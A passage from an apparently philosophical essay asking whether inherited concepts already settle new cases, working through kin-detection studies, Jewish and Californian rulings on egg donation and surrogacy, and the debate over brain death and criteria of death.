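| Biological function | The benefit that kept the word in use | Depends on the benefit; unsettled if the word helped equally with finding food and watching the sky |
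| Later use | The whole history of the word, including what comes after | Yes if they go on to include aeroplanes and no if they go on to exclude them; not yet settled if the future is open |

Only reference magnetism gives a definite answer without more information about the islanders. It uses naturalness to choose between meanings that fit their use of the word equally well. Field's account describes what we should say wherever the answer is "unsettled".

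Suppose every islander who sees the aeroplane calls it an ave at once. Their agreement would not show that the aeroplane had been an ave all along, because in the other version of the story they all agree, just as confidently, that it is not one. People can agree about a new case because they all met it in the same way, or because they followed whoever spoke first.

The concept of a polyhedron is a real example from geometry. Leonhard Euler noticed that a polyhedron's corners minus its edges plus its faces equals 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A solid in the shape of a square picture frame has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. As Shapiro relates, drawing on Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, some mathematicians dismissed such shapes as monsters that were not really polyhedra, while others accepted them and looked for a more general theorem. Geometers who share a modern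 definition will agree about the picture frame because the definition settles the case. Shapiro thinks it was not determinate in antiquity whether the frame was a polyhedron, and that there is no sharp fact about whether the later definitions preserved the old meaning.

Agreement is better evidence if people reach it independently, before any authority has ruled, and regardless of how they first encounter the case. Such agreement shows that they share a stable disposition, which is all that an answer requires on the dispositional theory. On Putnam's theory they could still all be wrong, just as anyone who called XYZ water in 1750 would have been. If Kripke's sceptical solution is correct, agreement entitles us to say what people mean, but it isn't evidence of any earlier fact about what they meant. Disagreement is also inconclusive, since people disagree about long sums even though those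 have correct answers.

For egg donation or the ventilator, we need to find out whether people would have agreed on the same answer if they had met a different case first. Psychologists can partly test this by presenting cases to different people in different orders, but they can't test it on a whole society, because a society meets a new technology for the first time only once.

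## Who is the mother when egg, pregnancy and upbringing come from different people?

When a child is conceived from a donated egg, one woman can be the genetic mother, another can give birth and a third can bring the child up. Old concepts differ in whether they already picked out one of these women as the mother. Of these concepts, the evolved mechanism is the easiest to test, because psychologists can measure which cues it responds to.

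### Recognising a sibling

Most of the evidence is about siblings. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, in *The architecture of human kin detection* (2007), proposed that the brain keeps an estimate of how closely related we are to each person we know well, and that this estimate affects both how much we help that person and how strongly we recoil from the idea of sex with them. They predicted that the estimate rests on two cues, since nobody can observe genes directly. The first is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn, because among our foraging ancestors such a baby was almost certainly a sibling. Only the elder of two siblings can have this cue, so the younger has to rely on the second, the number of years the two lived together while growing up.

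They surveyed more than 600 people, mostly of student age. Some participants counted the favours they had done each sibling in the past month and rated how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. Others rated how disgusting they would find sex with a sibling, or ranked nineteen kinds of wrongdoing, including sex and marriage between a brother and sister. Among participants who had not seen their mother care for the sibling as a newborn, those who had lived with the sibling longer tended to help more, feel more disgust and make harsher moral judgments. Among those who had seen it, help and disgust were high however long the two had lived together.

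The effects were modest. Among 128 pairs in which the participant was the elder, the correlation between the newborn cue and help was 0.32, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It was still 0.22 after the researchers controlled for years together. The correlation between years together and help was 0.24, but fell to 0.04 after they controlled for the newborn cue. Moral judgments followed the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.31 for the newborn cue, though this sample had only 30 people.

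*Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures* (Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues, 2016) repeated the part about helping in six samples. One came from a village of about 600 people in Dominica, where the researchers asked, among other things, how willing people would be to serve part of a sibling's jail sentence. The table gives the correlation between years lived together and help.

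| Sample | Newborn cue absent | Newborn cue present |
|---|---|---|
| California, first | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| California, second | 0.47 | −0.11 |
| Hawaii | 0.63 | −0.28 |
| Dominica | 0.35 | −0.28 |
| Belgium | 0.41 | −0.03 |
| Argentina | 0.19 | −0.06 |

The pattern was clear everywhere except Argentina, where it was marginally significant. The first Californian sample may not be new, since its participants have the same age range, average age and spread of ages as those who answered the questions about helping in 2007. Seeing one's father care for the newborn made no detectable difference.

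In the 2007 study, years together predicted both help and aversion, even towards siblings whom participants believed to be adopted or step-siblings. But Sznycer and colleagues found that the known degree of relatedness also predicted help, independently of the two cues, so knowledge seems to add to the effect of the cues without cancelling it.

The best-known evidence comes from unrelated children who were raised together. In Israeli kibbutzim, which were communal farms, children of about the same age slept, ate and learned together from infancy. Joseph Shepher examined nearly 2,800 marriages of people who had grown up this way and found only about a dozen within the same peer group. In Taiwan, some families adopted an infant girl and raised her to marry their son. Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than couples who met as adults.

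Critics point out that the adopted brides may have been unhappy for other reasons, such as ill-treatment in childhood. Wolf answered that the effect was strongest when the girl had arrived before she was about three, which ill-treatment alone does not obviously explain. The kibbutz evidence has a more serious problem. Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed sixty people who had grown up in kibbutzim and found little sign of aversion. Many interviewees remembered being attracted to their peers. Sznycer and colleagues think the evidence as a whole still favours Westermarck, but they concede that marriage and fertility records are only indirect evidence of what individuals feel.

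Suppose the mechanism does respond to kibbutz peers as siblings. Sznycer and colleagues say that such children "miscategorize each other as kin", which assumes that the mechanism's function is to track genes. As with the adopted sister, the peers count as siblings if we define that function by the cues the mechanism responds to, but not if we define it by the benefit that made the mechanism spread. More surveys will not show which description is right, because both predict the same behaviour.

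A boy whose mother carries and nurses a baby from a donor's egg seems to get the stronger cue in full. He would also get it if she brought home a baby whom a surrogate had carried from her own egg. Neither study shows how he would respond. Participants in 2007, and in every later sample except the Argentine one, counted as having had the cue only if they said that they and the sibling shared a biological mother. With a donated egg, the truthful answer depends on what "biological mother" means.

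### Kinship without genes

Many anthropologists deny that kinship was ever basically genetic. David Schneider did fieldwork on the Pacific island of Yap in the 1940s and at first translated the local words *citamangen* and *fak* as "father" and "child". He took this back in *A Critique of the Study of Kinship* (1984). A fak earned his place by working on his citamangen's land and showing him respect, and he could lose it to someone else if he didn't do so. Schneider concluded that anthropologists had wrongly assumed that other peoples shared the Western belief that kinship is based on blood.

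In *The Use and Abuse of Biology* (1976), Marshall Sahlins argued against the biologists that people live with and help those whom their society classes as kin, who are often not their closest genetic relatives. He added that many peoples have no fractions with which to calculate relatedness. Richard Dawkins replied that an animal can respond to relatedness without doing arithmetic, and the research on cues shows how that could work. But this does not address Sahlins's first point, about what societies count as kinship. In *What Kinship Is—And Is Not* (2013), Sahlins defined kinship as "mutuality of being", meaning that kin take part in one another's existence, so that one person's death or disgrace is partly the other's too. People can become kin in this sense by birth or by sharing food or land.

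Villagers on the Malaysian island of Langkawi told Janet Carsten in the 1980s that the body makes blood from food, above all rice, so people who eat from the same hearth gradually come to share blood. Children who have drunk the same woman's milk are not allowed to marry, even if different women gave birth to them.

The psychologists are mostly studying a mechanism, while Schneider, Sahlins and Carsten are mostly studying concepts that members of a society share. A mechanism that responds to nursing and a shared childhood might help explain why villagers on Langkawi think that milk and rice make people kin. Schneider's opponents, such as Harold Scheffler, held that kinship words everywhere apply first to relatives by birth and are then extended to other people. Even if Scheffler was right, that would not settle who the mother is after egg donation, because people who spoke of relatives "by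 birth" had never had to distinguish the woman who supplied the egg from the woman who carried the child. Nobody had even described a mammal's egg until Karl Ernst von Baer did in 1827.

### Jewish law

Jewish law is a useful test because rabbis try to apply an old category without changing it. Frank, Hermann and colleagues (2023), in *Ectogestative Technology and the Beginning of Life*, distinguish genetic, gestational and social motherhood. According to Halperin, in *Ovum donation, homograft of an ovary and gestational surrogacy*, Jewish law excludes social motherhood because it treats parenthood as a biological relation. The mother must then be either the woman who supplied the egg or the woman who gave birth. The choice affects whom the child may marry and whether the child is Jewish, since Jewish status passes through the mother. Doctors first reported a birth from a donated egg in 1984,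 and the first surrogate pregnancy with another woman's egg followed in 1985.

Halperin lists four possible answers: the genetic mother alone, the birth mother alone, both and neither. The first ruling he describes was made by Rabbi Binyamin Aryeh Weiss in 1908. Two years earlier, the surgeon Robert Morris had reported that a woman gave birth after he transplanted another woman's ovary into her. Most doctors doubted the report, as did Weiss, but he considered who the mother would be if it were true. Jewish law forbids the fruit of a tree in its first three years. According to the Talmud, the collection of rabbinic discussion from late antiquity, a young branch grafted on to an older tree becomes part of that tree, so its fruit is permitted. Weiss inferred that the ovary would likewise become part of the recipient, making her the mother.

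Rabbi Eliezer Waldenberg later extended this reasoning to egg donation and surrogacy. Rabbi Shlomo Zalman Auerbach rejected the comparison between people and plants. Even if one accepts the comparison, it fits Morris's patient better than a surrogate, because a grafted branch stays on the tree while a baby leaves the womb.

Other precedents for treating the birth mother as the mother involve people. Sefaria's *The Genetic Mother is the Halachic Mother*, a collection of the texts on each side, includes a passage about twins whose mother converted to Judaism while pregnant. In Jewish law a convert begins life again, without earlier family ties. Yet the Talmud applies the ban on sleeping with a brother's wife to these twins. So something after the conversion must have made them brothers, and the obvious candidate is their birth.

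In another passage, a rabbi explains why the Book of Esther mentions twice that Esther had no parents. He says that her father died when her mother conceived her and her mother died when she was born. The medieval commentator Rashi added that her mother was therefore never fit to be called a mother, which implies that motherhood begins at birth. A third text describes an embryo as mere water for its first forty days. Clinics transfer embryos within about a week of fertilisation, so on this view the embryo is not yet someone the egg donor could be the mother of.

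Rabbis who favour the genetic mother cite a passage about the three partners who create a person. God gives the soul, the father supplies a white seed that becomes the bones and brain, and the mother supplies a red seed that becomes the skin, flesh and hair. They also cite two texts that emphasise conception. One distinguishes children conceived after their parents converted from those conceived before. In the other, Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi concedes to his friend Antoninus that the soul enters at conception, because without it the embryo would rot like unsalted meat. Rabbi Avigdor Nebenzahl argues that if doctors implanted a dog embryo in a Jewish woman, nobody would circumcise the puppy on its eighth day. He concludes that the egg donor is the only mother and that the surrogate is no more than an incubator.

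None of the Talmudic texts about people deals with a case in which one woman conceived a child and another bore it. The mother of the twins had done both, and the red seed came from the woman who would carry the child. Nebenzahl's dog separates the two roles, but it shows only that pregnancy is not enough to make a child Jewish, not that supplying an egg is enough to make a mother. The opposite view, that only birth from a woman makes a mother, has an awkward result for the artificial womb that Frank and colleagues consider, which could carry an embryo to term but which nobody can yet build. A child from such a device would have no mother, which is the last of Halperin's four answers.

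Sources give two accounts of Auerbach's own position. According to the physician Avraham Steinberg, whose summary Sefaria reproduces, Auerbach held that both women are mothers in Jewish law. According to Halperin, Auerbach and Rabbi Yosef Shalom Elyashiv held that there is no certain proof either way, so the child must follow the stricter course that Jewish law requires in cases of doubt. Under either account, the child may not marry close relatives of either woman, and she must convert if either of them is not Jewish. But on the first account she has two mothers, while on the second she may have only one, and nobody knows which. The difference could affect an inheritance, because in Jewish law an heir with a doubtful claim generally loses to one whose claim is certain.

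Opinion has also shifted. Halperin, in an article that began as a 2011 lecture, wrote that most authorities had leaned towards the birth mother twenty years earlier, but that most now leaned towards the genetic mother. Jotkowitz (2011), in *Surrogate Motherhood Revisited*, reports the same change. Neither the texts nor the basic facts of reproduction had changed in those twenty years.

The order in which the cases arose may partly explain the shift. Weiss was considering a transplanted ovary, where the recipient seems the obvious mother. Later rabbis considered surrogacy, where another woman carries a couple's own embryo. If the order influenced them, they resembled the islanders whose verdict on the aeroplane depended on where they first saw one. But this is a guess, and growing familiarity with DNA tests could explain the shift just as well.

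### Two proofs of motherhood

Secular judges have also had to choose between the woman who provided the egg and the woman who carried the child, as the Supreme Court of California did in *Johnson v. Calvert* (1993). Crispina Calvert had had a hysterectomy but could still produce eggs. She and her husband agreed to pay Anna Johnson $10,000 to carry their embryo. The two sides fell out during the pregnancy, and both women claimed to be the child's mother.

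The court applied the Uniform Parentage Act, which California had passed in 1975 to give the children of unmarried parents equal rights. The judges acknowledged that surrogacy was virtually unknown then, but said that courts often have to apply statutes to situations the legislature never considered. Under the Act, a woman could prove she was a child's natural mother by showing that she had given birth, and the judges held that she could also prove it with a blood test. Johnson had the first proof and Calvert had the second, and the judges found nothing in the Act that ranked one above the other. They also held that California law recognised only one natural mother per child.

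The court had three principles. A woman who gives birth is the mother, a woman with the genetic tie is the mother, and there is only one mother. Nobody had needed to ask whether these were compatible while the woman who gave birth was always the one with the genetic tie. The judges kept all three as far as they could and added a tie-breaker. When birth and genetics identify different women, the natural mother is the one who intended to bring about the birth of a child she would raise as her own, which in this case was Calvert. The judges reasoned that the child would not have existed without the Calverts' intention. He would not have existed without Johnson's pregnancy either, but they answered that she would never have had the chance to carry him if she had said at the outset that she meant to keep him.

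The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the vote was 6–1 and that no American court had decided the question before. Justice Joyce Kennard objected in her dissent in *Johnson v. Calvert* that the Act did not support a test of intention and gave no other standard for choosing the mother. She would have decided by the child's best interests. She seems to have been right about the Act, since nothing the majority quoted from it mentions what a woman intended.

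It is harder to say whether the majority changed the concept of a mother. Using intention as a general test would drastically revise the concept, because a woman who conceives by accident and never wanted a child is plainly the mother of the child she bears. But the majority used intention only where the two proofs conflicted. If the inherited concept had left such cases open, the ruling was an admissible sharpening of it.

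The judges were unsure whether it had. They quoted a legal scholar on the old Latin maxim that gestation demonstrates who the mother is. This may mean that bearing a child makes a woman its mother, or that it conclusively proves a genetic tie, which is what matters. The same doubt came up in the research on siblings, where a cue might make someone kin or only be a sign of it. Lawyers who used the maxim never had to choose between the two readings, because in their experience the woman who bore a child was always its genetic mother. If the first reading was correct all along, the ruling reversed an existing answer. If the second was, Calvert should have won without any inquiry into what anyone intended.

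California has since given up the one-mother rule, at least in some cases. In *K.M. v. E.G.* (2005), E.G. had carried twins conceived from K.M.'s eggs, and the majority decided that both women were the twins' mothers. Justice Kathryn Werdegar dissented but accepted that a child can have two mothers, and she read *Johnson* as applying only where a second mother would be unwanted.

The test of intention does not cover every new case either. In 2022 an Israeli clinic discovered that it had put another couple's embryo into a patient by mistake. Both women had wanted a child to raise as their own, so the Californian tie-breaker would not have settled which of them was the mother. BioNews' *IVF embryo mix up Israel court determines parentage* reports that a Family Court declared the genetic parents to be the girl's parents. A higher court overturned this, according to Sharon's *District Court rules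 to keep IVF child with birth mother*.

In May 2025 Israel's Supreme Court left the girl with the couple who had raised her, but ordered that she also have a relationship with her genetic parents. Press accounts differ on the vote and the reasoning. *Supreme Court Rules Baby Sophie to Stay With Foster Parents* (Benson, 2025) describes a unanimous decision that stressed the child's stability. Israel National News describes a four-to-one decision that relied largely on the country's surrogacy law, which lets a surrogate keep the child if a court approves.

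### Who supplied the egg?

Piotrowska argues in *Why Is an Egg Donor a Genetic Parent* that it is not clear who the genetic mother is, although everyone who argues that the genetic mother is the mother assumes that it is. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, have a little DNA of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. If a woman's mitochondria carry a disease, doctors can move the nuclear DNA from her egg into a donor's egg whose nucleus they have removed, either before or just after fertilisation. The child then has genetic material from two women and a man. Britain was the first country to allow this, but it requires the donor to acknowledge that she will not be a genetic parent.

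The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, defended this position on the grounds that mitochondrial DNA does not make the child resemble the donor and is only a tiny part of the child's DNA. Piotrowska replies that resemblance is not what makes somebody a parent. A girl may have her mother's eyes because of how they are related, but that relation is what we are trying to define. Mitochondrial genes also help to cause every physical trait, because a body cannot develop without energy. On quantity, she points out that asexual organisms pass on all their DNA and human parents pass on half. If the share can vary that much, she sees no principled reason why a smaller one could not count.

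Piotrowska's point about quantity is the weaker one. Even if nobody can say what percentage of DNA makes a parent, that is ordinary vagueness, and there can still be clear cases at both ends. Mitochondria carry 37 genes, while the nucleus carries about twenty thousand that code for proteins. Her reply about resemblance raises a different problem, because we may not know which scale to use. In one experiment she describes, researchers put human brain cells into newborn mice, which then learned faster. This looks like a transplant. In another, researchers pressed three monkey embryos together, and newspapers announced the birth of monkeys with six parents. Piotrowska places mitochondrial donation between a transplant and reproduction, and thinks we cannot determine from biological facts alone where one ends and the other begins.

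Whether mitochondrial donors are genetic parents matters in practice in Britain, where people conceived from eggs or sperm donated since 2005 can learn the donor's identity when they turn 18. The rule exists because people want to know where they came from, and that reason would seem to cover mitochondrial donors too if they were genetic parents. Mitochondrial donation is also a problem for a rabbi who rules that the mother is the woman who supplied the egg, because one woman supplied the nucleus and another supplied nearly all the rest of the cell.

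### No answer, or one that is hard to find?

Abraham, a rabbi, wrote about the Israeli mix-up in *What Is Parenthood* (2022), soon after the girl was born. He doubts that the religious sources decide the matter and suspects that rabbis mostly follow their moral intuitions. He still argues that who should bring up the baby is a moral question, and he thinks it has a right answer. If we drew lots for her, he says, it would be only because we could not find that answer.

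Abraham also thinks that the concept of a parent is genetic, because in ordinary surrogacy nobody says that the surrogate should keep the child, and nobody doubts that the father is the man who provided the sperm. He finds further support in a ruling by Israel's chief rabbi, David Lau, who named the birth mother as the mother but wanted to trace the genetic mother so that the girl would not one day marry her brother. Abraham says that a son of the genetic mother would not be the girl's brother if the birth mother were her only mother.

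The argument about Lau is not persuasive, because a rabbi can rule one way and still take precautions in case he is wrong. When a reader pointed out that supporters of the genetic mother take the same precaution about the birth mother's children, Abraham replied that he had not known this. His argument from surrogacy has a bigger problem. Surrogacy and egg donation are biologically alike, since in both one woman's egg develops in another woman's womb. Yet people usually regard the woman who supplied the egg as the mother in surrogacy, and the woman who gave birth as the mother in egg donation. Piotrowska quotes the bioethicist Josephine Johnston, who says that the law and much of society now recognise the intended parents in both situations. Anyone who thinks genes decide who the mother is must say, as Nebenzahl does, that an egg donor is the mother even when she never meant to raise a child.

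Abraham may well be right that there is a correct answer about who should bring up the girl. But that answer could depend on her attachments, what the adults had been through and what each could reasonably expect. Its existence would not imply that the word "mother" had already applied to one woman and not the other.

A believer has a better reason to think that the answer exists but is hidden. If God gave the law, he foresaw egg donation even though the rabbis did not, and Auerbach's ruling of doubt could reflect ordinary ignorance. But a famous passage of the Talmud complicates this argument, because in it the rabbis declare that the law "is not in heaven" and follow the majority against a voice from above.

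Without such an author, it is hard to see what could make the hidden answer true. The two sides already know whose egg it was and who gave birth, and no further test would tell them anything relevant. The purposes for which people needed the concept do not settle which woman is the mother either, since genes matter for inherited disease, while pregnancy and nursing matter for a child's first months. Even incest rules are not simply about genes, since the Jewish ones also forbid sex with a brother's wife.

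The concept behind the statute and the Talmudic texts most plausibly ruled out all but two women, so that "mother" partially denoted each of them, in Field's phrase. Other societies may have had a more definite concept. On Langkawi, a woman who had nursed a child and fed her from the family hearth was the child's kin, whoever had supplied the egg.

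## Was a ventilated patient without brain function already dead before doctors decided the matter?

The question of whether someone is dead seems more likely than the question of who is a mother to have had an answer before anyone ruled on it, because dying is a biological process that does not depend on what a family intended. But until the 1950s nobody needed to know which part of that process was death. When the brain stopped working, breathing stopped too, and the heart stopped within minutes. All brain function was lost almost as quickly if the heart stopped first. A doctor who found no response, no breath and no pulse could therefore declare a death without asking which of the three mattered.

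### The Harvard committee

The mechanical ventilators that hospitals began to use in the 1950s can keep a patient warm, with a steady pulse, after the brain has stopped working for good. The brain controls breathing, but the heart has its own pacemaker and can keep beating without the brain as long as it receives oxygen. De Georgia's *History of brain death as death* describes an early patient whom the Boston neurologist Robert Schwab saw in 1954. The patient had no reflexes, made no effort to breathe and showed no electrical activity in the brain. Schwab concluded that the patient was dead, although the heart was still beating. In 1959 two French neurologists, Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon, named the condition *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma.

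Schwab later sat on the Harvard Medical School committee, chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, that made the condition a criterion of death. Its report, *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), gave two reasons for a new criterion. Better resuscitation had left some patients with a beating heart and a ruined brain, which burdened them, their families and the hospitals that needed their beds. "Obsolete criteria" for death could also cause controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplants.

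The committee also recommended tests. The patient had to show no response even to intense pain, no reflexes, and no effort to breathe during three minutes off the ventilator. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would confirm the diagnosis. Doctors were to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out hypothermia and sedative drugs, which can produce the same signs.

It is hard to tell whether the committee thought it was reporting a fact or changing a rule. It argued that a stopped heart had been an accurate enough sign of death in the past because the brain died within minutes of the heart stopping, which suggests that death had always depended on the brain. But it also called its criterion "new" and advised doctors to declare the patient dead before turning off the ventilator, warning that they would otherwise be disconnecting someone still alive under existing law.

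American judges had talked as if the law was clear. In 1950 a Californian court held that death does not occur until the heart stops beating and breathing ends. In *Smith v. Smith* (1958), a husband died at the scene of a car crash and his wife died in hospital 17 days later without regaining consciousness. The petitioner argued that the two had died at the same moment, because both lost the "power to will" in the crash. The Supreme Court of Arkansas refused to hear medical evidence for this and declared that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead."

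If these judges stated the inherited concept correctly, the Harvard committee revised it. But in the passages the committee quoted, neither court distinguished breathing from having a machine move air through one's lungs. Like the lawyers who said that gestation demonstrates who the mother is, the judges had never had to say which feature mattered.

The Harvard bioethicist Robert Truog doubts that the committee's medical findings settled the question. In the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018), he says that the committee was confident it could recognise patients who would never wake up, but that calling them dead is not entirely intuitive.

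### Four criteria

Doctors and philosophers have defended four main criteria of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* discusses all of them.

On the *circulatory-respiratory criterion*, people are dead when their circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped. On the *whole-brain criterion*, they are dead when every function of the brain has irreversibly stopped. The *brainstem criterion* concerns the lower part of the brain, which drives breathing and makes wakefulness possible. On this criterion, patients are dead when they have permanently lost the capacity for consciousness and can never again breathe unaided. On the *higher-brain criterion*, losing the capacity for consciousness is enough. Many philosophers support the higher-brain criterion, but no country has adopted it, and doctors have no validated tests for it.

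The criteria disagree about the following patients.

| Patient | Circulatory-respiratory | Whole-brain | Brainstem | Higher-brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator, with no brain function | Alive | Dead | Dead | Dead |
| On a ventilator, with a brain that only regulates some hormones | Alive | Alive | Dead | Dead |
| Vegetative: permanently unconscious, but breathing unaided | Alive | Alive | Alive | Dead |
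| Conscious for a few seconds after heart and breathing have stopped for good | Dead | Alive | Alive | Alive |

The hormone patient's condition is common. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, controls the release of vasopressin, which regulates the body's water balance. According to *A survey of American neurologists about brain death*, the hypothalamus still regulates hormones in more than half of patients correctly diagnosed as brain-dead, and about a fifth still show some electrical activity in the brain. The standard tests for brain death do not check for hormone regulation or electrical activity.

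Defenders of the whole-brain criterion reply that such remnants are mere "activity" and not "functions", or that they are not the functions that matter clinically. The 1981 President's Commission, an American advisory body on medical ethics, had drawn the distinction between activity and function for cells that keep working for a time without contributing to the organism. The distinction is sensible for stray electrical signals, but it does not work for the release of vasopressin, which keeps the whole body's water in balance. Counting only clinically important functions would mean adopting a different criterion.

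The brainstem criterion has a difficult case too, because an unusually narrow injury might abolish every reflex that doctors can test while leaving some fluctuating awareness. Defenders of the criterion answer that doctors should also look for damage to the upper brain before testing, and some prefer to speak of the loss of "the brain as a whole".

Even the circulatory-respiratory criterion is less definite than it was, because resuscitation has made "irreversibly" ambiguous. Suppose a patient's heart stops after doctors have withdrawn treatment at her request. A heart-lung machine could perhaps restore her circulation, but nobody will use it. Surgeons who want to transplant her organs usually wait five minutes to be sure that her heart will not restart by itself, and then treat her as dead. Bernat and others defend this practice by arguing that her loss of circulation is permanent, meaning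 that it will not reverse by itself and nobody will try to reverse it. The philosopher Don Marquis objects that she is not yet dead if doctors could still revive her. Before resuscitation, doctors had no practical need to distinguish a heart that would not restart from one that could not.

### Had brain failure always been death?

James Bernat, Charles Culver and Bernard Gert, two doctors and a philosopher, thought the ventilated patient without brain function had been dead all along. In *On the definition and criterion of death* (1981), they called the loss of the whole brain's functions "an implicit criterion of death" that had always applied. They later criticized the President's Commission in *Defining Death in Theory and Practice*.

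They start with a puzzle from the philosopher William James. A hunter walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. The hunter has gone round the squirrel if that means being to the north, west, south and east of it in turn, but not if it means passing from its front to its side, its back and its other side. People had never needed to separate the two senses. Similarly, they had not needed to decide whether "dead" meant that a man's organism as a whole had stopped functioning, that his breathing had stopped or that his heart had stopped, because these things happened at about the same time.

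Bernat and colleagues see no reason to prefer either sense of "going around", but they hold that the end of the organism as a whole is far closer to what people always meant by death than a stopped heart is. Their argument separates three levels. The *definition* of death is the permanent end of the functioning of the organism as a whole. The *criterion* is the loss of all brain functions, because they think the brain keeps the organism working as a whole. A missing pulse is only a *test*, which works because a brain without circulation soon fails. A man flattened by a steamroller is obviously dead, but death does not consist in being flattened. They say the same about the stopped heart, since a man with a pacemaker and an artificial lung may still be talking to his doctor.

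They also point out that "died" means the same thing in "Mr Jones died last night" and "the dog died last week". This is a good argument against the higher-brain criterion, at least when its defenders appeal to personhood, since nobody thinks the dog ceased to be a person. It gives less support to the whole-brain criterion, because clover also dies and has no brain. If "died" has one meaning for people, dogs and clover, that meaning cannot include any reference to the brain, so the whole-brain criterion depends on a further claim about what the brain does in animals that have one.

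The squirrel example is also an odd choice for people who believe the old concept had an answer. They say that "there never really was an old unambiguous sense" of going around, and that new technology showed that nobody had a clear definition of death. They may still be right that the end of the organism was the most important part of the old concept. But calling this "closer to what has always been meant" only compares imperfect candidates, and does not show that the concept already excluded the ventilated patient.

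### Patients who did not fall apart

The claim that the brain integrates the body turned out to be testable. *Death, unity, and the brain* quotes a defender who says the brain coordinates temperature, fluids, nutrition, breathing and circulation, and who calls a patient whose whole brain has been destroyed "a preparation of unintegrated individual subsystems". If that is correct, a body without a working brain should soon collapse, whatever doctors do.

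In 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon published a search of the medical literature and other records for patients whose bodies had not collapsed. Shewmon had once defended a version of the higher-brain view. He found about 175 patients whom doctors had diagnosed as brain-dead and whose hearts had gone on beating for at least a week. *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions* gives a breakdown with a slightly lower total:

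| Time maintained after diagnosis | Patients |
|---|---|
| At least 1 week | 161 |
| At least 2 weeks | 67 |
| At least 4 weeks | 32 |
| At least 2 months | 15 |
| More than 6 months | 7 |

Ventilated patients without brain function have kept their internal chemistry in balance, absorbed food, cleared waste, healed wounds and fought infections. Some children have grown and reached puberty, and some pregnant women have carried a fetus for weeks or months. One boy developed meningitis at four and met the criteria for brain death. He lived, or his body was alive, for another twenty years, mostly at home, with a ventilator and a feeding tube. At autopsy, pathologists found no identifiable nerve tissue in his skull.

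Shewmon chose his cases because they had lasted, so they do not show how often patients last that long. *Taking the pulse of brain death* (Gambardella, Nappi and colleagues, 2024), which Bernat co-authored, gives a better idea. It covers 1,610 patients from 47 publications. Their hearts kept beating for eight days on average, ranging from under two hours to nineteen and a half years. Nobody who had been in the condition for a week or more recovered. However, there were nine misdiagnoses, including one in a newborn who recovered fully.

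The condition is hopeless and, in most patients, brief, but neither fact makes it death, since terminal illnesses are also hopeless and often brief. Shewmon's longest cases show that a human body can stay organised for years without a functioning brain. In his view, most of the brain's so-called integrative functions improve a unity the body already has rather than create it.

Some defenders reply that the surviving functions are not really integrative. Others say that an organism must integrate itself, and that a patient who needs a ventilator no longer does. Shewmon has pointed out that many intensive care patients whom everyone counts as alive need more technical help than his long-term cases. Saying that those patients are conscious, or may be again, is not a sufficient reply, because consciousness is a different reason for calling someone alive, and it would not distinguish brain death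 from a permanent vegetative state.

In 2008 a second presidential body, the President's Council on Bioethics, offered a new justification. It proposed that an organism is alive as long as it does its "fundamental vital work," which means being open to its surroundings, being able to act on them to get what it needs, and feeling a drive to do so. Trying to breathe is evidence of all three, so a vegetative patient who breathes is alive and a patient whose brain has failed is dead. Critics called this ad hoc, though it is at least a plausible account of what matters in the life of an animal. But the Council had kept the old conclusion after giving up the main argument for it, and it is hard to believe that everyone who used the word "dead" before 1950 was relying on an account that nobody had yet written.

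The dispute about "integration" may also have no biological solution. *How many ways can you die?* observes that the first defenders of brain death said little about what an organism is, except that its parts must work together, and that Shewmon could use the same vague idea to reach the opposite conclusion. Biologists have several concepts of an organism, which differ on when an organism ceases to exist. Doctors could know everything about the boy with meningitis and still have to choose whether to classify him as dead, much as chemists had to choose how to classify heavy water.

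### Chiong's argument

Winston Chiong, an American neurologist and philosopher, thinks the search for a definition of death was the mistake. In "Brain Death without Definitions" (2005), he argues that neither of the main kinds of definition fits all the clear cases. If death is the end of the organism as a whole, a severed head kept alive by a machine would be dead even if it could blink and feel. If death is the end of the person, a vegetative patient is dead even though she breathes and has reflexes and sleep-wake cycles.

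Chiong explains this by treating life as a cluster concept, one tied to several features with no fixed set that is necessary and sufficient. These features include being conscious, trying to breathe, having a heartbeat, responding, growing, resisting decay and having a body that works as a whole. Someone with all of them is alive, and someone who has lost them all is dead. When a person has only some of them, certain features count more than others. Consciousness is so central that it may be enough by itself. Less central features are not enough alone. For example, we do not think robots are alive, even though some are complex and respond to their surroundings.

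A cluster concept still has clear cases, and Chiong uses two of them to reject criteria of death. A man whose heart has stopped for good, but who is conscious for a few more seconds, is alive. The circulatory-respiratory criterion implies that he is dead, so it conflicts with the concept it is supposed to make exact. A vegetative patient who breathes without help is also alive, so the higher-brain criterion, which counts the patient as dead, fails too. The ventilated patient without brain function is neither clearly alive nor clearly dead. The whole-brain criterion can therefore make the old concept more exact without contradicting it, and Chiong thinks society may adopt it because it is practical.

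On this view, the patient Schwab examined in 1954 was neither determinately dead nor determinately alive. The Harvard committee drew a line that the existing concept of death had left unsettled. It neither discovered a death that earlier doctors had missed nor, as some of its critics believe, redefined living patients as dead.

Chiong's test allows more definitions of death than he needs it to. The brainstem criterion also passes, as long as doctors can exclude the rare patient who might still be aware. So does a proposal that the lawyer James Bopp sent in 2022 to a committee considering a new American statute. Under Bopp's proposal, people are dead only when their circulatory, respiratory and neurological functions have all stopped beyond any possibility of resuscitation. The man in cardiac arrest is alive while he is conscious, and the vegetative patient is alive because she breathes, but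 the ventilated patient is also alive. If Chiong is right about the concept, a society could have classified the ventilated patient either way without making a mistake about what death is, and it would have to justify its choice on other grounds.

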